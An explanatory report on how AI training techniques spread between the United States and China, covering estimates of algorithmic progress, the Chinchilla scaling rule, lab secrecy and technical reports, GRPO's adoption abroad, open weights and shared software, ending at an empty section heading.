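# How AI techniques cross borders between rival powers, and which routes could be closed

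## What spreads when an AI technique spreads

AI techniques are methods for building, training or running artificial intelligence systems. Examples include neural network architectures, training recipes and ways of preparing the text that a model learns from. A technique invented in one country reaches developers in a rival country when they read a paper, hire someone who has used the method, copy code or steal files. This spread is usually called diffusion, and each route is called a channel. The United States and China are the main case because their companies train the most capable models and techniques pass between the two countries in both directions.

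The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by an international panel, names three inputs to progress at the frontier: computing power ("compute"), algorithms and data. Compute comes from chips, which a government can count and refuse to sell. A technique is information, so its inventor still has it after a rival gets it, and the rival can use it on whatever chips it owns.

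### Counting a technique in chips saved

Researchers measure a technique by the compute it saves. A new method that reaches the old performance with a third of the training compute has a compute-equivalent gain of three. For an old method A and a new method A′, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain at a compute budget C as the number f(C) for which A′ performs as well with compute C/f(C) as A does with C.

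OpenAI's o1, the first "reasoning model", is a good example. Its developers trained it to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI, an AI research institute, estimated that GPT-4o, the likely predecessor, would have needed about nine times as much compute to match o1 on a set of PhD-level science questions. The change probably added less than a fifth to the cost of training, though some of the gain comes from the extra compute o1 uses each time it answers.

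Algorithmic progress is the sum of such gains over time, expressed as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a range of two to six times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about six, but between one and fifty depending on the family of models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* offers a guess of ten, with an 80% interval of two to fifty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate, based on the models that have reached each level of capability with the least compute so far.

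Estimates of algorithmic progress are imprecise, partly because companies often don't disclose their training compute and partly because the estimates measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three well-known estimates agree only by coincidence. All three have the required compute halving every six to eight months, but two concern training and the third concerns the cost of running a model. The evidence doesn't support a much more precise figure than a severalfold improvement each year.

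It is also unclear how much of the progress comes from algorithms. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* paired each year's public model recipe from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public collection of training text, and trained small models on the combinations. Better data produced a 12.0-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. A rival that copies only the architecture may therefore miss most of the gain, at least at that small scale.

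### What a technique is worth when something limits chips

The compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If better techniques also triple the value of each unit of compute every year, the combined increase is fifteenfold a year. A compute cap (an agreed or imposed limit on the computing power used for AI) would remove the fivefold growth in compute but leave the threefold gain from techniques. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates, using a statistical model, that even with training compute held fixed, capability rises each year by about as much as it would from a sixfold increase in compute.

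The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much a lead or lag in techniques matters. In 2025 Anthropic, an American developer, spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, and techniques become three times as efficient each year. Having techniques two years newer than the leader's would nearly make up the difference, since 3² = 9, while having techniques two years older would turn the tenfold disadvantage into a ninetyfold one. If a treaty gave both sides the same chips, most of the remaining gap would come from techniques and the data they work on.

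All this assumes that a technique saves everyone the same proportion of compute, which is doubtful. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. If gains grow with scale in this way, a follower short of chips gets less out of a copied technique than its inventor does. A cap would also slow the discovery of new techniques, because some look unimpressive until someone tries them on a large run. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the experiments used tiny models and the conclusions about large ones rest on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI points to contrary evidence from a recent year in which models improved without much growth in training compute.

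### Five things that can cross a border

"China has the technique" can mean at least five different things, and they leave a follower with very different amounts of work.

The least that can spread is the news that a technique works. This news contains no method, but it removes the risk that the research direction is a dead end, which often stops laboratories from committing chips and people. Epoch AI compares the effect to the four-minute mile. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Several laboratories had their own reasoning models within months of o1's appearance. A company can hardly keep such news secret without also withholding the product.

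A written recipe gives a follower more to work with. A paper or technical report can set out the architecture, the settings and the order of the training stages, so the follower doesn't have to search for them. The follower still has to run experiments to find out whether the recipe works with its own data and at its own scale. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which Epoch AI reads as a sign that borrowed knowledge doesn't eliminate the cost of research.

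A follower who has the code no longer has to write a working program from a description, a step where small errors can ruin the result. But the follower still has to get the code running on particular machines. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes the problems that the developers of Solar Open, a model with 102 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), had on a cluster of 60 machines with new Nvidia chips. Standard software did not yet support the chips. Throughput dropped by more than a fifth when the team went from 16 machines to 60, and a fault in data loading made start-up take over eight hours.

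Know-how is practical skill that is hard to write down. People learn it by doing the work or by working beside someone who has it. Examples include recognising that a training run is about to fail and guessing which of twenty promising experiments deserves the chips. Know-how crosses borders mostly with the people who have it. A follower that hires such a person still has to supply the data and the machines, and probably has to rebuild the tools the newcomer left behind.

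Finally, the finished model itself can spread. Anyone who has its weights, the full set of learned parameters, can run and adapt it without paying for the training. The follower cannot learn the training data or the recipe from the weights alone, so it must still work out for itself how to make the next model. If a company sells access but keeps the weights, a rival can still train on the model's answers, which is known as distillation. Epoch AI expects distillation to narrow a tenfold gap in compute but not close it.

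### A technique that fits in a sentence

A result from 2022 shows how little it can take for a valuable technique to cross borders. Until then, the standard advice on how to use training compute came from a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, which recommended that developers with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. Models grew accordingly, and most of the large ones of the next two years were trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), whatever their size.

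Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, to find the best mix of model size and training text for a given amount of compute. They analysed the runs in three ways and got nearly the same answer each time, that the amount of text should double whenever the model doubles in size. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using as much compute as DeepMind had already used for Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam of school and professional subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%.

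The finding reduces to a rule of thumb, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives as about 20 training tokens per parameter. To use it, a developer also needs to know that training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. This means C ≈ 6ND, where C is the budget in operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens.

C = 6ND and D = 20N

C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

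N = √(C/120)

For a budget of 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, C/120 is 10²². N is the square root of that, 10¹¹, or 100 billion parameters, and D is 2 trillion tokens. A developer that kept to the usual 300 billion tokens would have spent the same budget on a model of about 670 billion parameters, larger than any dense model of the day that Hoffmann and colleagues list. It would have cost more to run than the 100-billion-parameter model and, on their evidence, performed worse.

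Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this correction was worth a factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets, if developers had been following the earlier advice. Finding it took hundreds of training runs and a company with the chips to do them, but applying it takes only a pocket calculator. The paper came out in March 2022, and in April Google DeepMind (2022) explained the result on its website, where any developer in the world could read it for free.

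Even here, a follower still had something to work out. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) notes later research finding that the best ratio depends on data quality, with better text needing fewer tokens per parameter. Developers have since deliberately gone far beyond 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* puts frontier models at up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio. The original number is now mostly out of date, but a careful reader could still use the method of settling such questions with many small runs before paying for a large one.

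### A skill that no sentence conveys

Keeping a large training run going takes another kind of knowledge. During training, engineers watch the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its text, which should fall smoothly. Sudden jumps in it, called loss spikes, have troubled large runs for years, and *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) still lists their cause as an open problem. The *K2-Horizon* (2026) team, whose largest model has 375 billion parameters, dealt with spikes by stopping the run and restarting from an earlier saved state. A published loss curve can hide these spikes and restarts. The *K2-V2* (2025) developers assembled the "clean" history of their run by joining the saved states that led to the final model, but they also, unusually, analysed the abandoned branches.

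*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model of 1.6 trillion parameters built by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Restarting the training did not solve the problem, because the spikes came back. The company's engineers traced them to extreme values in the layers where the network sends each token to a few of its many specialised parts. They found and published two remedies that worked, but admitted that they have no full theory of why either one does. A reader can copy the remedies, but if a different model fails in a different way, the reader has no full theory to work from and needs people who have dealt with similar failures.

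Training a large model also requires dealing with machine faults. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a job on 1,000 chips that went through 28 separate runs in ten days, some because hardware or software failed and others because engineers wanted to change something. Many faults produce no error message. In one case a chip was returning wrong numbers, and finding the faulty machines took more than eight hours of stress tests. One bad result can contaminate the update that every other machine receives. Methods that did well in small tests often did poorly at full scale. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) attributes 78% of interruptions on a job with about 32,000 chips to hardware, and reports that people often had to investigate numerical faults by hand.

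ByteDance did write all this down, and the system in its paper kept a three-month run on 9,600 chips productive 97% of the time. Know-how becomes written knowledge as engineers understand it better and automate parts of it. But the paper describes the faults that ByteDance met on its own machines. Building an equivalent system is still a large job, and the Solar Open team's troubles suggest that each new generation of chips brings faults that nobody has yet described.

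The usual measure, compute-equivalent gain (the compute saved at a fixed level of performance), also undervalues this kind of knowledge. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* argues that model research contributed mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable, which this measure mostly misses. Gundlach and colleagues concede that several changes with small measured gains made training much more reliable. The measure is therefore most informative about techniques that cross borders easily, like the Chinchilla rule, and least informative about skills that are hard to transfer.

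### Traffic in both directions

DeepSeek-V4 uses techniques from American companies. Its training software adapts ZeRO, a memory-saving method from Microsoft, and its network uses SwiGLU, which Noam Shazeer published at Google in 2020. American laboratories can now use DeepSeek's remedies for loss spikes in turn. Epoch AI cites two earlier DeepSeek inventions, MLA and GRPO, as evidence of good research by a company short of chips, though it credits OpenAI and Google with most of the largest advances, including scaling laws and reasoning models. It adds that the big laboratories also read the open literature. Copying therefore does not necessarily help a follower narrow the gap.

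### Open channels and closed ones

A channel is open when a rival can use it without needing permission or breaking a law, as with a conference paper or a free download. It is closed when someone has put up a barrier to using it. Techniques still get through closed channels, most plainly by theft. The three ways to close a channel differ in who decides and whom the decision binds.

A company can withhold its work by leaving the recipe out of its technical report or keeping the weights on its own servers. This needs no law and takes effect at once, but it binds only that company, and a competitor that has made the same discovery may publish it the following month. The company can also easily change its mind. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in July 2024 for releasing models openly. According to Epoch AI, the company then moved towards closed models, and by April 2026 it was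 planning to eventually offer open versions of its next models.

A government can forbid people to share a technique. American law, for instance, treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, known as a deemed export. A prohibition binds companies and universities that would rather publish, but only within the borders of the state that issues it. It does not stop a rival's own researchers from finding the technique, or someone in a third country from publishing it.

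Rivals can also agree that each will restrict its own side, perhaps as part of a treaty that limits compute. Only this sort of agreement binds both the leader and the follower. Each would need a way to check that the other was complying, which is much harder for a method than for a building full of chips, because a method can be as simple as the Chinchilla rule, which someone could have passed on in a phone call.

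## What frontier labs publish and what they now withhold

Until about 2023, frontier labs (companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day) published many of their most important techniques. The leading American labs have since largely stopped. Several Chinese labs still publish detailed methods, which developers in the United States and Europe use.

### What the transformer paper gave away

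In 2017 eight researchers working at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer. Most earlier language networks read a sentence one word at a time, while a transformer can process all the words of a training text at once. For each word it computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. It compares the word's query with the keys of the words around it, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

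Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values for the whole text, d is the length of each key, and softmax turns scores into weights.

A good engineer could have reproduced much of the design from that formula and a diagram, but the paper also gave the number of layers, the schedule for raising and lowering the learning rate, and the results of variants the team had tried. For example, using one attention mechanism per layer instead of eight lowered the standard translation score by 0.9 points, so a rival who read the paper didn't have to repeat that experiment. The smaller of the two main models took twelve hours to train on eight chips, and the team put its code online. A year later OpenAI released the first of its GPT models, which use a version of the same design (the T stands for transformer).

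### The retreat

OpenAI was still fairly open in 2020, when its GPT-3 paper gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters, and listed the sources of the training text with the proportions of each. Its GPT-4 report of March 2023 left out the architecture, size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety, and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time. The report did disclose that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Rivals could learn from this that such forecasts work at that scale, but not how to build the model.

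Google DeepMind published the Chinchilla rule in 2022, but in April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the company had begun vetting its papers more strictly (as described in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, and "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces one researcher's comment: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

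A six-month delay is modest. If techniques become three times as efficient each year, a rival that learned everything six months late and discovered nothing itself would need about 1.7 times (√3) as much compute to keep up. Refusing to publish at all probably matters more. DeepMind also blocked some papers altogether, including ones with sensitive information about its Gemini models, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

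By 2026, American frontier labs routinely withheld technical details about their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, training data size or training time for several of their most compute-intensive models, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*. Published parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years because the companies most likely to have built larger models have stopped reporting their size. Actual models have probably grown during that time.

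### Three attempts to measure openness

The release of training code comes closest to measuring the sharing of technique alone, because the code is a recipe that a machine can run. Stanford HAI counted these releases among the models on Epoch AI's notable list, which are picked by hand for state-of-the-art results, historical importance or heavy citation. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and made it open source for four. In 2020, about as many models had open-source training code as had withheld code. The count misses a lot of published technique, since a company can keep its code and still describe its methods in a long report.

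*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Seven companies filled in reports about their flagship models, and the researchers collected public information on the other six. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025.

I would not lean on that fall.

The researchers replaced 55 of the indicators, kept nine unchanged and made several stricter. Half as many companies submitted reports as the year before. These changes may explain part of the decline, but some of it is real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but withheld it in 2025, and fewer companies now describe their training stages and the purpose of each.

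About fifteen of the hundred indicators concern technique, by a generous count. Most of the rest cover matters such as energy use, usage policies and protection for whistleblowers. Separating the two groups changes how American and Chinese companies compare, as these scores from Wan and colleagues show.

| Share of indicators satisfied | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | DeepSeek | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
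| Model information (size, architecture, parent models) | 0% | 0% | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| Data properties | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Compute | 0% | 11% | 0% | 44% | 11% |
| Risks | 60% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Safety measures in the model | 80% | 40% | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Someone who wants to build a similar model learns far more from DeepSeek than from OpenAI, even though OpenAI scores slightly higher on openness when averaged over all the main topics (38% to DeepSeek's 33%).

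The third measurement is a count of papers. Quentin Loisel, Alejandro Sandoval-Lentisco and John Ioannidis examined 317 AI companies valued at over a billion dollars, in a July 2026 preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* gives the main results. More than half of the companies (166) had never led a research paper. The group led 950 of the 919,486 AI papers published worldwide in 2025. OpenAI alone had 39.4% of the group's citations, and Megvii, a Chinese face-recognition company, had 26.6%.

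The study is weak evidence about techniques because it covers start-ups, not the research divisions of Google and Meta, and counts a paper the same whether it contains a training recipe or a survey of users. Ioannidis is mainly worried about companies that make claims nobody can check, as the blood-testing company Theranos did. The most relevant figure may be that only eight researchers at OpenAI, which has about 4,500 employees, had written five or more papers.

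### What still gets out

American laboratories still publish a good deal. They usually release a system card or model card with a new model, describing how they tested it. Twelve of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclose capability tests, which a rival can use to see how far behind it is, and on which tasks. But Wan and colleagues found that the cards generally leave out essential information about the model itself.

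Safety research is a larger exception than it may seem. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, of which it identifies 1,178 as being on safety and reliability. It finds that company research increasingly concentrates on testing and on alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend. Alignment methods are often training methods. In 2022 OpenAI published its method for training InstructGPT, in which people rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the first model trains to score well with the second. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. The method became a standard part of building chatbots. Interpretability papers, which try to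 explain what happens inside a trained network, probably give a rival less to copy.

Labs also publish what their models have achieved. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) describes a preprint that OpenAI released with academic physicists on a particle physics formula that GPT-5.2 conjectured and an internal OpenAI model proved. A rival learns from such a preprint that language models can do this kind of work, but not how to train a model to do it.

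When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, which reinforces the attempts that earn a reward. Its charts showed accuracy rising with more of this training and with more time spent on each answer. OpenAI did not publish the training recipe, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. Anyone could still use the product and measure its speed, price and mistakes. Four months later, DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, with a paper explaining how the model was trained.

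### The Chinese technical reports

DeepSeek's report on V3, the model underneath R1, is a good example of what Chinese laboratories disclose. V3 has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The report describes the architecture, how DeepSeek divided the work across chips, and a way of doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers to save memory and time. According to the report, training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek stated that this excludes earlier research and experiments, but much of the excited coverage in early 2025 left that out.

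Moonshot, another Chinese developer, published a similar report on its trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 in 2025. Moonshot had adapted Muon, a training algorithm that the American researcher Keller Jordan and collaborators had released publicly the year before. At large scale, some of the model's attention scores grew out of control, so Moonshot added a step that shrinks the weights responsible when a score passes a threshold. It reported training on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. Alibaba's report on its Qwen3 models lists the layers and attention heads of each model and describes four stages of training after pretraining.

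All three reports are much vaguer about data. Of the transparency index's five indicators on data properties, DeepSeek and Alibaba each satisfied only the one for stating how much data they used. This omission is serious if better data has contributed more than better model recipes, as small-scale experiments suggest. A foreign reader of these reports gets the architecture and much of the training method, but still has to assemble a comparable collection of text.

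So far there is little evidence that Chinese labs are publishing less. DeepSeek was still publishing in detail in 2026, when it explained how it dealt with loss spikes in V4. Alibaba has been more selective. In September 2025 it announced Qwen3-Max, then its largest model, with a short post rather than a full technical report, and did not release the weights. This is only one company protecting one product, but American companies also began by withholding details of individual products.

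### GRPO, from Hangzhou to Paris and Seattle

One technique in DeepSeek's papers has well-documented origins abroad. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang et al., 2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that simplifies PPO, which OpenAI published in 2017.

Training of this kind needs a way to judge whether an answer was better than expected. PPO usually relies on a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate what to expect. GRPO does without it. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer's score, or advantage, depends on how its reward compares with the others:

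Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model answers a mathematics problem four times and gets it right once, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, about 1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. Training then makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If the four answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

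DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1 in January 2025, and Western developers took it up within months:

- The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, used it for its OLMo 2 32B model in March.
- Microsoft used it for Phi-4-reasoning-plus in April.
- Nvidia used it for the largest of its Llama-Nemotron models in May.
- Mistral, in Paris, used a modified version for its reasoning model Magistral in June.

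Mistral satisfied none of the transparency index's indicators on model information for Medium 3, but it published in detail how it trained Medium 3 further to produce Magistral. It reported that the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 26.8% to 73.6%. An index of what companies disclose about their flagship models can therefore miss techniques that they publish elsewhere.

Foreign researchers also improved the method. In 2025, a team in Singapore showed that GRPO's original formula penalises long wrong answers too lightly, which encourages a model to ramble when it is wrong. The team proposed a correction. Mistral changed the same part of the formula and borrowed another modification from ByteDance and Tsinghua University in Beijing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish enough for outsiders to tell whether they use GRPO.

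### Why laboratories withhold, and what it costs them

Competition explains most of the pattern. The developers whose models probably used the most compute are also the most secretive about it, and Wan and colleagues suggest that companies see their compute as an advantage worth hiding. IBM satisfied every indicator on data, compute and methods, but it put the whole cost of its model at about $10 million, and a company that far from the frontier has less to lose by disclosing how it built its model.

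The risk of lawsuits is another reason to withhold information, at least about data. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion, and a developer that lists its data sources may give evidence to the next plaintiff. Laboratories would therefore withhold some of what they now hide from Chinese rivals even if they had no rivals.

The security argument for withholding details is harder to test. A parameter count or a list of training stages is more useful to a competing company than to a criminal, which suggests that fear of misuse is not the main reason for hiding them. If the concern is a rival state, though, the competitive and security arguments are largely the same, because the companies that would use these details are the ones the government wants to slow down.

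For a decade, technology companies attracted academics by promising that they could go on publishing, according to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*, but by early 2024 the top AI companies were asking staff to keep results secret. That must put off some potential recruits, but there is little sign that it has hurt the companies much. Investors don't seem to mind either. Loisel and colleagues found essentially no correlation (0.017) between a start-up's valuation and its number of papers.

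The harm to outside scrutiny is better documented. Google promised at an international summit in 2024 to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card and published a simplified six-page card three weeks later, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). A company can publish its safety tests while keeping its training recipe secret, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores in the transparency index show, though few do so thoroughly. AI News reports that most frontier models have no published results on common tests of fairness and security.

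Of the harms of withholding research, slower shared progress is the hardest to measure. The head of Iris.ai, a European start-up, predicted that DeepMind's restrictions would stifle innovation, but her company benefits from free research. The training method GRPO is better evidence. DeepSeek published it, outsiders found and fixed a flaw within about a year, and DeepSeek could read the correction for free. A laboratory that keeps such a method to itself must rely on its own staff to find the flaw.

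## Preprints, conferences, open code and open weights

When researchers publish a technique, developers in any country can usually download it for free within days. The paper goes to an online archive, the code to a code-sharing site and any trained model to a hosting site. DeepSeek used most of these channels when it released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Other developers' use of that release gives a good idea of how useful each channel is to foreign developers.

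### From preprint to working copy

DeepSeek posted the R1 paper on arXiv, an archive of preprints (papers that have not yet passed peer review). arXiv's moderators check that a paper is on topic but not that its results are right. Readers learned that DeepSeek had used GRPO, what it had rewarded the model for, and the order of its training stages. They also learned that DeepSeek had tried grading each step of the model's reasoning and searching through possible answers as game-playing programs do, but had given up on both after they failed.

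Few papers are this frank about failures, so a follower may use chips to test methods that others have already found don't work. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has a category for papers about negative results, but NeurIPS (2026) tells authors to expect a high bar for them. Its handbook also limits the main text to nine pages, though authors can put more in an appendix.

Code shows details that a paper omits, such as the exact order of operations or settings that seemed too minor to mention. Most of it goes to GitHub, which had 5.6 million AI projects in 2025 by Stanford HAI's count. NeurIPS encourages authors to submit code but lets them describe their method in other ways, and it accepts that some code will run only on special hardware or with paid software. DeepSeek's GitHub page for R1 had the paper and instructions for running the model, but no training code.

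DeepSeek put R1's weights on Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models and datasets, under a licence that lets anyone use, change or sell them. A foreign developer with enough machines could then run R1 or fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples). At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 671 gigabytes, too much for eight of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) therefore separates the date of a release from the date when a particular group can use it.

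Attempts to reproduce R1 began within days of its release. Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley used DeepSeek's approach to train a small model on a number puzzle, for less than $30 by their account, and saw it learn to check its own attempts. They started from one of Alibaba's Qwen models and used a training library from ByteDance, so this American reproduction of a Chinese technique relied largely on a Chinese model and Chinese software. It confirmed that the method worked, but only on a puzzle.

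Staff at Hugging Face tried to rebuild the training data and code that DeepSeek had not released. By May 2025 they had published 350,000 worked solutions and a small model that roughly matched one of DeepSeek's smaller ones. But they generated the solutions by running R1 itself, so they had a substitute for DeepSeek's data without learning how DeepSeek had made it.

*Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of DeepSeek's paper in September 2025, months after developers in Seattle and Paris had started using the method. DeepSeek had revised the paper after reviewers pressed for more detail, and the published version put the cost of the reasoning training at $294,000, excluding the cost of the underlying model.

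A few developers release almost everything. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data, code and intermediate saved states of its OLMo models as well as the final weights. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B comes close to Grok 4, a model nearly 90 times larger, on several tests, and credits this to careful selection of the training text. On a competition mathematics test, however, OLMo 3 scored 78.1%, while the other models in the comparison scored over 91%. A follower can therefore download the full training data and code for a good model, but not for one of the best.

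### What the weights give away

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets its architecture too. The files list the number of layers, their width and the number of specialised parts, and the software that runs the model has to specify how these connect. In November 2023 an outside developer noticed that Yi-34B, from the Chinese start-up 01.AI, had the same architecture as Meta's Llama except for the names of two components. Using Llama's architecture had saved 01.AI the work of designing its own. The company acknowledged the borrowing and agreed to restore the names, but said it had trained the weights from scratch.

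The files also contain traces of the training data. One of the files is the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. Developers usually build a tokenizer by taking a sample of text and repeatedly merging the pair of symbols that occurs most often, so the order of the merges shows which pairs were common. Jonathan Hayase, Alisa Liu and colleagues showed in 2024 that this order is enough to estimate the mix of languages and computer code in the sample. They estimated that 39% of the sample for GPT-4o's tokenizer, which OpenAI makes public, was in languages other than English. Developers can train the model itself on a different mix, so such an estimate is only a clue to the model's training data.

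John Morris and colleagues got further in 2025 by comparing a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. They searched public web text for documents that would push the weights in the same direction, then trained a new model on those documents. On a test of sorting news stories by topic, the new model got 80% right, compared with 65% for a model trained on randomly chosen documents and 88% for one trained on the original fine-tuning data. The task was small, and the method needs both sets of weights. Nobody has done anything comparable for the trillions of tokens in a full training run.

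The weights don't show how the developers filtered their data, when they changed the learning rate, what they rewarded or which runs they abandoned. A follower who only wants to improve the present model can often do without this information. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compared official open-weight models with versions fine-tuned by others. In every size class, the best fine-tuned versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals on standard tests, with the largest gains among small models. The comparison somewhat overstates how well the fine-tuned versions perform, because there are many of them and the best of a large group will do well partly by luck. Some may also have been trained on material close to the test questions.

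### Software that both countries write

AI models depend on shared software that receives less attention than the models do. Facebook created PyTorch, the most widely used toolkit for building and training neural networks, and handed it to an independent foundation in 2022. A year later Huawei joined the foundation's top tier of members, although the company had been on an American trade blacklist since 2019. Huawei wants PyTorch to run well on its own AI chips, which would make it easier for Chinese developers to do without Nvidia's.

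vLLM, a program for running language models that began at Berkeley, contains a technique of its own. As a model writes, it stores the keys and values of all the earlier tokens. Older programs reserved enough memory for the longest answer the model might give, and most of that memory went unused. vLLM hands out memory in small blocks as the answer grows, much as an operating system does, so one chip can serve more users at once. Jin and colleagues put the gain at two to four times as much output for a similar waiting time. Anyone who installs the program gets this improvement without having to understand it.

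DeepSeek wrote in April 2025 that it trained its models with PyTorch and had built its system for running them from an early copy of vLLM. By then it had published several of its own components, including fast code for its attention method, and vLLM's developers added support for them. DeepSeek decided not to release the whole system, saying that the code had diverged too far from vLLM, depended on internal tools and would need more maintenance than a small team could provide.

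Programmers expelled from open-source projects because of their nationality could still use the software. In October 2024 the Linux project removed about a dozen Russians from its list of maintainers, citing legal compliance, but anyone in Russia could still download Linux and modify it. If American projects expelled Chinese contributors, they would lose those contributors' future work, while Chinese companies would keep all the code written so far.

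### Who picks up whose models

Chinese developers now supply a large share of the world's open-weight models. Alibaba alone released more than 100 models from its Qwen 2.5 family in 2024. To find out who uses them, Jin and colleagues combined records of model releases with activity on GitHub, scientific papers, US patents and government policy documents.

They first looked at how developers reacted when Washington tightened its restrictions. They counted forks, the personal copies of a project that developers make in order to change it. Around major American policy events, weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project on the Chinese side and by 0.012 on the American side. The difference of 0.131 is about one extra fork per project every seven or eight weeks. It was largest around the export controls that directly limited access to chips. After the controls of October 2022,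 Chinese research also shifted towards methods that save compute, such as compressing models and fine-tuning only a small part of them.

Jin and colleagues call this an association. Forking a repository takes little effort and often leads to no further work, and Chinese interest in language models was growing quickly for other reasons in the same years. The shift in research is more plausibly an effect of the American chip controls, because scarce chips give researchers an obvious reason to work on efficiency. If the controls did cause that shift, they encouraged techniques that American developers could then download.

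The findings on how models spread depend less on timing. Developers in both countries adopted major open models, Chinese and American, at similar rates just after release. Adoption then levelled off earlier in the United States and kept growing in China. In scientific papers, researchers in the two countries engaged with Chinese models about equally often. Company researchers cited models from both countries, but modestly favored those from their own country. A citation can mean anything from building a product on a model to listing it in a table of test scores, so these figures are a better measure of awareness than of dependence.

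US patents, by contrast, often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues suspect that companies use the Chinese models but avoid saying so in a legal document. Delay could also explain the difference, because the US patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing, and Chinese models became popular with American developers only in 2024 and 2025. If delay is the main cause, Qwen and DeepSeek should appear in many patents within the next year or two.

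China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023. Developers there get the same models from mirror sites or from ModelScope, Alibaba's equivalent, and Chinese companies still upload their own models to Hugging Face for users abroad. Blocking one website evidently does little to stop the spread of files that anyone may copy.

### Co-authors and citations

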